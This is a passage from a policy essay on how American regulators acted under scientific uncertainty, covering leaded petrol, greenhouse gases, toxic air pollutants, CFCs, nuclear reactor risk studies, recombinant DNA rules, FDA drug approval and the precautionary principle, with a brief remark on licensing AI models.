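where p is the probability of the harm, s its severity and k the level of danger at which the law applies. If a 10 percent chance of 1,000 poisonings is enough, so is a 1 percent chance of 10,000.

This has the form of a risk measure, since p × s is expected harm. But Wright never gave a value for k, and nobody in the case put numbers on p or s. He compared the case with one that another appeals court had decided the year before, about a mining company that was dumping asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior. Several towns got their drinking water from the lake, and an unproved medical theory held that swallowing the fibres caused cancer. That court found a danger because cancer is so severe, and gave the company a reasonable time to stop because the risk was remote. Wright concluded that the evidence against lead was stronger,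 and the EPA had also chosen to cut lead gradually rather than ban it immediately.

The court accepted a collection of imperfect studies in place of proof. Their results are in micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood. Symptoms of poisoning usually appeared at 80 to 100, and the EPA treated anything above 40 as a warning.

| Evidence | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation for a "standard man" | City air and an average diet could together bring blood lead to 40 | Theoretical |
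| Survey of seven cities | Higher blood lead in city districts than in nearby suburbs | No such link between one city and another; no control for diet |
| Women living near a main road | 23.1 at about 4 metres from the road, 17.6 at 122 metres | No difference in a second area, where all the homes were further back |
| Prisoners in a sealed chamber | Blood lead rose from about 20 to 37 in 18 weeks | Twice as much lead as in the worst city air |
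| Tracing lead isotopes | 28 percent of blood lead came from the air | One man, with early results from a second |

None of these would have settled the matter. Wright held that scientific evidence is cumulative, and that the court needed to find only a rational basis in the evidence as a whole. The EPA could draw conclusions from trends, imperfect data and suspected relationships, but could not act on "hunches or wild guesses". He added that the court might well have upheld a decision not to regulate lead, so the ruling confirmed the EPA's legal authority without deciding whether the agency was right about lead.

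Ethyl had also argued that the government could regulate lead from petrol only if that lead was dangerous by itself. Wright answered with the example of a child who has 30 micrograms of lead from food and another 30 from the air. Neither amount is harmful alone, but the total of 60 is a definite threat. Under Ethyl's test, the government could never act against either source.

Judge Malcolm Wilkey, writing for three of the four dissenters, thought the majority had allowed the EPA to regulate by guesswork. "All true risk assessment is based on facts and nothing else," he wrote. He agreed that the EPA could consider other sources of lead, but he wanted it to show that petrol added a measurable amount of lead to the body and that this amount caused a significant hazard. The fourth dissenter, Judge George MacKinnon, accepted that the law was precautionary but found that the EPA had not yet demonstrated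 a factual basis for the danger.

Wilkey also objected to the EPA's procedure. The agency released its final health paper on the same day as the rule, and the paper relied on studies the agency had received only in the preceding months. In May 1973, one of these studies, on children in Newark, had found no significant link between blood lead and traffic. It found one in November, after the researchers added more children. *Precautionary Controls* (1976), a commentary in the Environmental Law Reporter, answers that the companies lost little, because the new studies had the same weaknesses as the old ones and the EPA had not changed its approach since its second paper, on which anyone could comment. That is probably right about the outcome, but an agency that has no number to offer depends even more on letting opponents examine its reasoning, and I think this was the dissent's best point.

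Later evidence went heavily against the companies. Average blood lead in the United States fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, closely tracking the fall in refiners' use of lead. Scientists have since concluded, as Oren notes, that even very low levels of lead cause neurological damage such as loss of IQ. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now flags children with 3.5 micrograms of lead per 100 millilitres of blood, less than a tenth of the warning level that the industry had called too strict. In 1985 the EPA had enough data for a full cost-benefit analysis, and it cut the limit to a tenth of a gram per gallon. The data came partly from the earlier restrictions, because falling lead use gave researchers the comparison that previous studies had lacked. One success doesn't prove the method, since the FDA also acted early on saccharin, and the tumours in rats turned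 out to be weak evidence about the risk to people.

### Greenhouse gases under the same test

Wright had said that the Act's section on new-car emissions used the same test of danger. In 1977 Congress adopted his reading and rewrote both sections to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health or welfare. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants, and in 2009 the EPA found that six of them endanger the public. Opponents argued that the agency should have stated how much warming or what concentration of gas was dangerous. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit relied on *Ethyl* to reject this argument, holding that the law did not require a precise number.

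The finding lasted until February 2026, when the EPA withdrew it and abolished the greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) argues that the Act does not authorise vehicle standards aimed at global climate change, and that such standards cannot materially affect it anyway. The agency had earlier proposed to dispute the science as well, but according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), it expressly declined to do so in the final rule and treated the evidence on climate change as legally irrelevant. National Law Review's *EPA Pulls Trigger on Greenhouse Gas Regulatory Rollbacks* (2026) reports that the repeal took effect on April 20.

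The EPA's main reason would apply no matter how good the estimates of climate damage were. Its second reason is closer to Ethyl's argument about lead, because the EPA treats one source of a worldwide problem as too small to matter. The arguments differ, though, because Wright could point out that petrol was the large source of lead that was easiest to reduce, whereas American cars produce only a small part of the world's greenhouse gases.

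About 20 states, several large cities and environmental groups have challenged the repeal in the D.C. Circuit. In July 2026 they asked the court to pause the case, complaining that the EPA had added a new analysis, with undisclosed methods and data, to the final rule. Wilkey made much the same complaint in 1976, but about a regulation rather than a repeal. In the post *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, Menton (2026), an opponent of the 2009 finding, calls the motion a delaying tactic. As of mid-August, the parties had not begun to file their main arguments.

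The EPA had also left in place a separate finding for power plants, although it was preparing to repeal the standards for them. Chemnick (2026), in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback*, suggests a reason for the delay. The Justice Department was about to argue in the Supreme Court that cities could not sue oil companies over climate change because the Act makes the EPA the main regulator of these emissions, which is awkward to argue while the EPA denies having that power.

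### Toxic air pollutants

For factory emissions that cause cancer and other serious illness, the 1970 Act required the EPA to list each hazardous pollutant and set a limit that protected public health with "an ample margin of safety". A regulator can set such a limit for a poison with a known safe dose. But the EPA assumed that carcinogens have no safe dose, and some environmental groups concluded that it had to forbid such emissions altogether. Garrett and Winner (1992) write in *Regulation of Hazardous Emissions* that a zero limit would have put many major industries out of business.

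The EPA mostly avoided the problem by listing very few pollutants. Between 1970 and 1990 it listed eight, including asbestos, benzene and mercury, and issued final standards for seven of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026). EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary Title III* reports that industry was releasing about 2.7 billion pounds of toxic pollutants into the air each year, and that the agency's studies suggested these might cause 1,000 to 3,000 cancer deaths annually. The EPA could therefore roughly estimate the total harm, but that estimate was not enough to determine what to require of a particular plant.

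In 1987 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the limit need not be zero. The EPA first had to decide what level was safe without considering cost, and could then weigh cost and feasibility in adding a margin of safety. For benzene, the agency proposed several definitions of safe risk, among them a lifetime risk of one in 10,000 or one in a million for the most exposed person, and a total of one fatal cancer a year. It settled on one in 10,000 as the presumptive limit. The calculation assumed that the most exposed person lived next to the plant and breathed its emissions 24 hours a day for 70 years.

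Garrett and Winner blame the delay both on the need for a risk calculation and on a widespread belief that toxic emissions mainly threatened workers, which lasted until companies had to publish figures on their releases in 1989. Congress responded to the delay in 1990 by writing a list of 189 pollutants into the law and telling the EPA to set technology-based standards. These standards require what good equipment or practice can achieve, so the EPA can set them without calculating the risk that remains.

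For existing plants, the standard must be at least as strict as the average of the best-performing 12 percent. In a hypothetical industry with 50 plants, suppose the cleanest six emit 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4 kilograms of a solvent for each tonne of product, an average of 3. Every large plant in the industry must then emit no more than 3 kilograms per tonne. The regulator needs to know what the plants emit and what equipment they use, but not how much harm each dose of the solvent causes. Because four plants already meet the limit, an owner would find it hard to argue that meeting it is impossible.

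Congress had already made this change for water. Before 1972, states set quality goals for rivers and lakes, and officials could enforce them only by working out which of many factories had polluted the water. The 1972 law required every factory that discharged waste into a river to have a permit. Factories had to meet limits based on the best practicable technology by 1977, and stricter limits later. The law kept a health-based rule for toxic pollutants, but the EPA set standards for only six of them before it switched to technology-based limits for toxic pollutants too.

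One objection to such standards is that they ignore where the harm falls. Suppose one of the 50 plants stands in a desert and another next to a school, and both must meet the same 3-kilogram standard. The desert plant may spend millions to protect almost nobody, while the children at the school may still face a risk that most parents would find unacceptable. The law professors Bruce Ackerman and Richard Stewart argued in 1985 that uniform technology rules wasted billions of dollars and gave companies little reason to develop cleaner technology. They were replying to Howard Latin, another law professor, who had defended uniform rules on the grounds that agencies could carry them out but rarely had the information needed to tailor limits to each place.

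Congress addressed half of the complaint by requiring the EPA to review the remaining risk within eight years of setting a technology-based standard. If the most exposed person still has a lifetime cancer risk above one in a million from a known, probable or possible carcinogen, the EPA must issue a further rule, though that rule need not bring the risk down to one in a million. This second stage brings back arguments about toxicity values, such as the one over ethylene oxide, but only after the plants have installed their equipment. Later periodic reviews cover only technology, according to the Congressional Research Service.

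The new approach produced far more rules. The EPA has set standards for over 230 kinds of source, although it missed many of its deadlines. By its own figures, emissions of toxic air pollutants fell by roughly three-quarters between 1990 and 2017. Part of that fall came from cleaner cars and fuels, and tonnes of emissions do not measure how many cancers the rules prevented.

### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) looked like ideal chemicals. They don't burn, they are barely toxic, and manufacturers used them in spray cans, refrigerators, foams and solvents. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that this stability was the trouble. CFCs last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms, which then destroy ozone:

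Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so it can repeat the cycle many thousands of times. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light, so people would get more skin cancer if there were less ozone. When Molina and Rowland published, nobody had observed any loss of ozone from CFCs.

The National Academy of Sciences made several estimates of how much ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC releases continued at about their current rate.

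| Report | Estimated eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7 percent, with a range of 2 to 20 |
| 1979 | About 16 percent |
| 1982 | 5 to 9 percent |
| 1984 | 2 to 4 percent |

The estimates changed because chemists kept revising the reaction rates in their models and adding new reactions. A new laboratory measurement of one reaction was a major reason the 1979 estimate was higher.

American regulators banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, when the official estimate of ozone loss was still about 7 percent. They argued that the possible harm was serious and slow to reverse, since CFCs stay in the air for decades, and that spray cans were not essential. DuPont, the largest producer, and others in the industry wanted to wait for better evidence, and in its 1976 report the Academy had itself considered a delay of up to two years reasonable. But the ban cost little, because manufacturers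 could switch to hydrocarbon propellants or pumps and many shoppers had already given up aerosols. In 1980 the EPA suggested that it might also limit CFCs in refrigerators and foams, where substitutes were much harder to find. Industry organised against the idea, and the agency dropped it.

In 1985, British scientists reported that spring ozone levels over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted this loss, because the models left out reactions on the surface of ice clouds. The official estimate of ozone loss had reached its lowest point while the actual loss was becoming severe.

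Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The negotiators deliberately left the hole out of their case and relied on the broader theory that CFCs deplete ozone, and on projections in which CFC use kept growing. The treaty required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. It also required expert panels to review the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years from 1990, and it let the parties tighten limits on chemicals already covered without negotiating a new treaty. In 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

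Because of the reviews, governments could start without agreeing on one estimate. The reviews were also needed because halving CFC use would have let chlorine keep building up in the stratosphere. Aircraft measurements made in the weeks around the signing linked the Antarctic ozone loss to chlorine. The 2022 review projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic.

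In 1987, CFCs were largely easy to replace in spray cans, but no cheap substitute was ready for refrigerators or many solvents. The common explanation that CFCs were easy to replace therefore accounts for only part of the treaty's success. DuPont had shelved its research on alternatives around 1980, when it expected no further regulation. In 1986 it said it could have them in about five years if there was a market, which the treaty then created. Some replacements later proved to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those too.

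Low expected costs mattered a great deal. The EPA's analysis of the treaty put the cost to the United States at about $21 billion and the benefits at about $3.6 trillion, mostly from avoided deaths from skin cancer. The benefits estimate depended on assumptions about people who would not be born for decades, but even if it was 100 times too high, the benefits would still have exceeded the costs. The treaty was also easier to reach because only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and American producers preferred a treaty to a domestic law that would not bind their European rivals. Even so, DuPont's chairman told three senators in early March 1988 that the evidence did not justify a complete phase-out. Later that month an international panel reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

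## How did governments regulate new technologies that had no accident record?

Lead and CFCs had been on the market for decades when regulators turned to them, so researchers could measure blood, air and ozone. Regulators deciding whether to allow something new have no such data. American officials faced this problem with nuclear reactors in the 1940s and with genetically altered bacteria in the 1970s. They also face it with every new medicine, but they can make the developer produce data before the product goes on sale.

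### Reactors before probabilities

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear programme after the war and later both promoted and licensed civilian reactors, at first relied on distance. In the late 1940s, a safety committee under the physicist Edward Teller proposed to keep people out of a circle around each reactor:

R = 0.01 × √P

where R is the radius in miles and P the reactor's power in kilowatts. For a 250,000-kilowatt reactor at Hanford, the government's plutonium works in Washington state, the radius was five miles. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, recounts that the committee justified this caution by its own ignorance. But the circles ran past the edge of even the huge Hanford site. A power reactor of the 1970s, which produced about 3.2 million kilowatts of heat, would have needed a radius of 18 miles, or about 1,000 square miles without residents.

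The AEC turned to the design of the plant instead. Designers had to show that the plant could cope with the worst accidents that engineers considered credible, such as a complete break in the largest cooling pipe. These are called design-basis accidents. Designers also built in margins, for instance by assuming that a piece of safety equipment would fail when the plant needed it. The AEC also wanted several barriers between the fuel and the public, an approach known as defence in depth. As the Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes it, sealed metal tubes hold the fuel, a steel cooling system encloses the tubes, and a containment building encloses the cooling system.

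An inspector can check requirements like these, because calculations and tests can show whether a building will withstand the steam from a broken pipe. But somebody had to decide which accidents were credible, and that meant judging their probability, even though nobody put a figure on it. Designers had to plan for the loss of outside electricity, for example, but could ignore a meteorite strike.

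In 1966 the AEC's advisers realised that the barriers were less independent than they had thought. The containment building would probably hold the melted core of a small reactor, but the core of one of the large new reactors might melt through the steel vessel and then breach the building as well. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later explained that the industry could no longer say the worst accident would harm nobody outside the plant, and instead had to say that a terrible accident was possible but very unlikely (quoted in Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*).

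Nobody could show how unlikely a major reactor accident was. General Electric put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down when needed at less than one in 400 trillion, while experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Atomic Energy Commission staff adopted an informal goal of one major accident per million years of reactor operation, but could not check whether any plant met it. If reactors run for a total of n years without an accident, we can be 95 percent confident only that the yearly rate per reactor is below about 3/n. To confirm a rate below one in a million with that confidence, 100 reactors would have to run for about 30,000 years without an accident.

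### The Reactor Safety Study

The AEC had political reasons to want a number anyway. In 1957 a study for the agency had estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. The study called the probability exceedingly low, based on a poll of experts, but admitted that no one would ever know it exactly. Some of the experts had refused to give a figure. An update in 1965 raised the estimate to perhaps 45,000 deaths because reactors had grown. The AEC tried to soften this result with probabilities. One contractor's calculation allowed for an accident every 500 years of reactor operation, or two a year among 1,000 reactors. Another method implied that a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had one accident. The AEC did not publish the update.

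By 1972 a senator, environmental lawyers and the EPA were pressing the Atomic Energy Commission about reactor accidents. The commission hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate how severe and how frequent accidents would be. According to Wellock, the commission's leaders hoped the new study would supersede the 1957 one and persuade the public that reactors were safe. Commissioner James Ramey, who for months resisted a full study of accident consequences, said, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it."

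American commercial reactors had not had any meltdowns for Rasmussen to count, so he estimated the risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and switches, many of them from coal-fired power stations and chemical works. His team combined these rates using two kinds of diagram. A fault tree starts from the failure of a system, such as emergency cooling, and works back to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that would cause it. An event tree starts from a mishap, such as a burst pipe, and works forward through the safety systems, branching at each one according to whether it works.

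Suppose a pipe in an invented reactor bursts once in 1,000 years. Two emergency pumps stand ready, and either can cool the core alone. Each fails once in 100 attempts, so the fault tree gives a chance of 1/100 × 1/100, or one in 10,000, that both fail. The core then melts, and the containment building leaks in one melt out of ten. The event tree multiplies the three steps:

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/10 = 1/100,000,000 per year

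An analyst repeats this for every other sequence that could release radiation and adds up the results.

The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose one pump failure in ten comes from a maintenance mistake that disables both pumps. The chance of losing both rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 900, and a release becomes roughly 11 times as likely, although each pump is as reliable as before. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. They can include such failures in the calculation only if they think of them, and no procedure guarantees that they have thought of them all.

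The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) took about 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. By the time it appeared, Congress had abolished the AEC because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and had given its licensing work to the NRC. Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year, far higher than the one in a million that many experts had assumed. For the 100 reactors that the country expected to have by about 1980, that meant a chance of one in 200 per year. But the team also concluded that most melts would hurt hardly anyone. It put the chance that the 100 reactors would cause an accident with 1,000 deaths at one in a million per year, the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many people.

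An executive summary compared reactor risks with those from meteorites, air crashes, fires and lightning. Insurers and coroners had counted deaths from lightning, but the reactor figures came from a model, and the summary gave the uncertainty in their probabilities as a factor of five either way. It did say that a broader part of society should judge which risks were acceptable.

### The retreat and the accident

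Congressman Morris Udall complained that the study's summary gave a misleading impression of certainty, and the NRC asked seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the estimate for a core melt was too high or too low. They were certain that the study team had understated the uncertainty, but could not say by how much. They criticised thin data, poor statistics and the treatment of common-cause failures, and doubted that fires and earthquakes mattered as little as the team had concluded. They found the calculations so hard to follow that outsiders could hardly check them. Reviewers from the industry's side agreed on most points but thought the estimates were probably too pessimistic, according to *Comparison of the EPRI and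 Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*.

Yet the Lewis group thought fault trees and event trees were sound and wanted the NRC to use them more. It complained that the agency had neglected one of the study's best results. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human errors contributed a lot to the risk, while regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe.

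In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary. In a policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), the agency said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall accident risk as reliable. It still supported the method, and staff could use it to compare designs or rank possible accidents. This distinction is sensible because an error that makes every estimate ten times too low does not change the ranking.

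Two months later, a maintenance error at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania kept backup pumps from supplying water, and a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Operators misread their instruments and shut off pumps they needed, and part of the core melted. The containment building held, and little radiation got out. Rasmussen's team had studied a different design and had not predicted this sequence, but the accident began as a small leak and grew through human error. Official inquiries called for more risk assessment, a method that Wellock says had been dead "for two months".

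The accident cast doubt on the study's headline figure of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. American power reactors had by then run for about 450 years in total. At the study's rate, the chance of a melt so soon was about 2 percent, or about 11 percent at the pessimistic end of the team's stated range. But one accident is too little evidence to establish a frequency. Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis group, said decades later that the study's frequencies were more or less right, and a 1990 NRC study, with 15 more years of data, found the plants safer than Rasmussen had.

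### The 0.1 per cent rule

The NRC still had to decide how much safety was enough. In August 1986, a few months after the Chernobyl disaster, it adopted two safety goals for people who live near a nuclear plant. Accidents at the plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to their risk of dying quickly from all other accidents, and the plant's operation should add no more than 0.1 percent to their risk of dying of cancer from all other causes.

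About two Americans in 1,000 died of cancer each year, so the second goal allows 0.1 percent of that, or two deaths in a million. In a town of 10,000 people beside a reactor, where about 20 people die of cancer each year, the plant may cause on average one extra cancer death every 50 years. The goal for quick deaths is stricter, at about five in ten million per year. The commissioners chose 0.1 percent because it seemed negligible compared with the risks people already live with.

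The Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes that these goals were a policy statement and not a regulation, but they influenced many later decisions. They also leave out much of what people fear about reactors, since a plant could meet both goals and still have an accident that makes a region uninhabitable. The Fukushima accident in 2011 forced more than 100,000 people from their homes, although nobody died of acute radiation sickness.

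The risk calculations also remained controversial. The Union of Concerned Scientists points to Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee nuclear plants with the same design and the same owner. Analysts first calculated that Watts Bar was about 13 times more likely to have an accident than Sequoyah, then recalculated and found it was twice as likely. When the NRC endorsed wider use of risk assessment in 1995, it told its staff to use the method alongside the older safety margins and barriers.

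There is little sign that the numbers made people trust nuclear regulators. The AEC began the study partly to restore its authority, but Congress abolished the agency before the final report came out. Wellock writes that public support for nuclear power eroded throughout the 1970s. After the NRC's retreat, *Nuclear Reactors*, a January 1979 broadcast of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, described opponents as having received a psychological boost. Support might have fallen faster without the study, and Three Mile Island did damage that no estimate could have prevented. Still, an agency that people already suspected of salesmanship had published a number with too much confidence and then had to take it back. The same analysis proved useful to engineers once they used it to find weak points. It led, for example, to a 1988 rule on what a plant must do when it loses all AC power.

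### Genes in the laboratory

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut a gene out of one species and splice it into another. They usually put it into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which copied the gene as it multiplied. Some strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut. If a laboratory strain carrying genes from a tumour virus escaped, it could conceivably spread cancer. Nobody had seen this happen or had the failure rates needed to build a fault tree.

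The biologists raised the alarm themselves. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford and other leading scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two types of experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes these as giving bacteria a resistance to antibiotics that they did not already have, and joining DNA from animal viruses to the small loops of DNA that bacteria pass around. The letter also advised caution with animal DNA in general. Nobody had the power to enforce this voluntary pause.

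In February 1975, 150 scientists from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with journalists present. They recommended that most recombinant DNA experiments go ahead under containment that matched what the Congressional Research Service (1982) calls their "perceived hypothetical risk". The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned the recommendation into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

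*Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, a 1983 account by Talbot, an NIH official, describes two containment scales. The physical scale ran from P1, an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets. A P3 laboratory drew air inward so that germs would not drift out. The biological scale ranked the bacteria from EK1 to EK3. EK1 was a standard laboratory strain that already survived poorly outside the laboratory. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the strain further, for instance by making it die in sunlight or depend on nutrients that are scarce in nature. No more than one in 100 million of these bacteria could preserve the foreign DNA under natural conditions. EK3 required further tests to confirm that the strain was safely weakened.

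A laboratory could make up for a lower level on one scale with a higher level on the other. For most experiments that inserted random pieces of monkey or human DNA, it could use P4 with an EK2 strain, or P3 with an EK3 strain. The guidelines treated DNA from animals closely related to humans as more hazardous than DNA from a frog, because it was more likely to contain viruses that could infect people. The guidelines also banned some experiments.

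The limit of one in 100 million applied to bacterial survival, not to the risk of harm. Biologists could test in a laboratory whether bacteria met it without knowing what harm a survivor would do. Very few bacteria would survive to do harm if they proved dangerous, though biologists would have wasted some effort if they proved harmless.

The guidelines bound only NIH and the researchers it funded, although other federal agencies soon adopted them. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject in 1977, partly to cover private companies, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

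### Who set the terms?

Scientists had proposed the pause, run the conference and recommended the rules. NIH's first advisory committee had 14 members, all of them scientists. Senator Edward Kennedy objected in 1975 that scientists alone had decided to impose the pause and then to lift it. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff compared the scientists to arsonists who had formed their own fire brigade. The organisers of Asilomar also limited the meeting to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people, which worried many outsiders more. NIH, like the AEC, oversaw work that it existed to promote.

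The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, reviewed the rules independently. In 1976 its council asked Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to stop all P3 and P4 recombinant DNA work while a citizens' board looked into it. The members included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business, and none of them had known anything about the subject. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony. In January 1977 they recommended that the research proceed under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed.

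The Cambridge review weakens the suspicion that the scientists had written rules to suit themselves, because people with no stake in the research examined the rules and kept nearly all of them. It does not fully answer Kennedy, because the board inherited a framework that experts had built and was mainly deciding how to do the research safely rather than whether anyone should do it. The board's members had no estimate of the risk either, but they could examine specific precautions, question scientists on both sides and say no, and that was apparently enough for the council to accept the result.

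The rules soon became looser. In June 1977 a group of experts concluded that the standard laboratory strain was harmless and that inserted DNA could not turn it into a dangerous germ. Scientists in a P4 laboratory also put the DNA of a virus that causes tumours in mice into *E. coli*, gave the living bacteria to mice, and found no infection. In December 1978, after sending its draft and its reasons to more than 2,500 people, NIH lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted others. It also enlarged the advisory committee to 25 members and reserved at least six places for people who knew about subjects such as law, ethics or public attitudes. From then on anyone could propose a change, and NIH revised the guidelines about every three months.

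By 1983, according to Talbot, thousands of laboratories had done such work without demonstrating any hazard. Some scientists concluded that the alarm had been a mistake. With hindsight the early rules were too strict, but nobody could have known that in 1975, and the delay lasted a few years. The more serious criticism is that loosening the rules also depended on experts who wanted to do the research. NIH responded by publishing its reasons and letting outsiders dispute them.

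### New medicines

Under a 1938 law, an American drug company had to send the FDA evidence that a new medicine was safe. If the agency did not object within 60 days, the company could start selling it. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, found the evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the 60-day period. While the application was pending, doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. It harmed some 10,000 children worldwide, but few in the United States.

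In 1962, Congress began requiring companies to show that a medicine was effective as well as safe, with "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". The FDA now had to approve a medicine before it could be sold, whereas previously a drug could go on sale if an overworked reviewer did not act. The new standard also applied to older medicines, and by 1984 the FDA had judged about 1,050 of the roughly 3,400 products it reviewed to be ineffective.

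Companies meet the burden in stages. They first test the compound in animals and then usually give it to a few dozen healthy volunteers, mainly to look for harm and find a tolerable dose. Next they test it in a few hundred patients, and then perhaps several thousand. In the larger trials, researchers randomly assign patients to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment. If 60 of 1,500 patients on a placebo have a stroke and only 30 of 1,500 on the drug do, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the drug has probably prevented about 30 strokes. Researchers can draw this conclusion without fully understanding how the drug works.

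Clinical trials work because researchers can learn from one patient's bad reaction without it harming the other patients. The patients have also agreed to take part, and the researchers can stop the trial. None of this holds for a catastrophe. A regulator cannot randomly assign half the country's cities to host a reactor that may melt down, because the first bad result would be the disaster the trial was meant to prevent.

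Even drug trials miss rare harms. The 3/n rule applies to drugs as it did to reactors, so if 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. In November 2004 the FDA approved natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, on strong early evidence that it prevented relapses. Three months later the maker suspended sales because patients had developed a rare and often fatal brain infection. Investigators reviewed about 3,000 people who had taken the drug in trials and found three cases, a rate of one in 1,000, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000.

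The FDA thus had a much better measure of risk than nuclear regulators had, but it still had to decide whether one in 1,000 was too much. It would almost certainly not have accepted that risk in a hay-fever tablet, but patients told its advisers that they would accept it to stay out of a wheelchair. In 2006 the agency let the drug back on the market, though only through a programme that registered every patient and monitored them for the infection.

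FDA reviewers make such judgements in a fixed format called a benefit-risk framework. They write down how serious the disease is, what other treatments exist, what the new drug does for patients, what harm it causes and how doctors could limit that harm. For each of these they record the evidence, the gaps in it and their conclusion, then explain the decision in words. The agency uses plenty of statistics but has declined to reduce a decision to one score, because it would then have to fix in advance how many brain infections equal one prevented relapse.

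Critics have called the system both too strict and too lax. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the flow of new medicines by more than half without making them noticeably better. People also die when they are denied a useful drug, but nobody can name them, so officials have more reason to fear a bad approval than a needless delay. AIDS activists protested such delays outside the FDA's headquarters in 1988, and the agency later created a faster route for drugs that treat serious diseases. In 2021 it used that route to approve aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, although none of its 11 outside advisers had found the main evidence convincing. The agency and its advisers disagreed despite having good trial data and a careful format, and three of the advisers resigned in protest.

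### Substitutes for a risk number

Regulators had no figure for the probability of disaster, so reactor regulators required margins and barriers, NIH required containment, and the FDA put the burden of proof on companies, which meet it through a staged release. Outsiders can check each of these without first agreeing on that probability, by inspecting a cooling system, counting surviving bacteria or reanalysing a trial.

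The substitutes for an accident record differ in how much a regulator can learn from them. NIH could relax its rules within three years because scientists could study the feared organism inside a sealed room. The FDA learns from each group of patients before it allows a larger one. Reactor engineers could test pumps and pipes, but they could not measure the rate of meltdowns by experimenting on full-sized plants, which is one reason regulators kept safety margins after they began estimating the probability of accidents. Staged release works only if the early failures are small, visible and reversible. Anyone who wants to license AI models the way the FDA licenses medicines would have to say which failures would show up in the first hundred users and which would appear only after the model had reached everybody.

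## How much evidence should a government need before it acts?

An evidentiary standard is the amount and kind of evidence that a government must have before it acts. American courts held the regulators of lead and benzene to different standards. The D.C. Circuit accepted suggestive studies from the EPA in the lead case, while the Supreme Court required OSHA to show a significant risk in the benzene case. Precautionary standards, like the one in the lead case, require little evidence, but how little depends on the version.

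### Versions of the precautionary principle

The mildest version of the precautionary principle in wide use is Principle 15 of the 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. It bars governments from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. This removes one excuse for delay but requires little else. A government that does nothing can still say it found no cost-effective measure, and it would need some idea of the size of the risk to know whether that was true.

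The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) allows officials to act once somebody has identified a possible harm and scientists have evaluated the evidence as completely as they can but still cannot determine how large the risk is. The Commission adds that the lack of a "quantitative evaluation of the probability" of harm does not justify inaction, and that officials should consider the views of a scientific minority if they are credible. It treats the acceptable level of risk as a political decision. Officials may respond with a ban, but they may also fund research, warn the public or decide to do nothing.

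If they restrict something, the restriction must be proportionate and consistent with their treatment of similar, better-understood risks. They must compare the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, though not only in money, and review the measure as the science develops. It has no fixed expiry date because it lasts until scientists know more.

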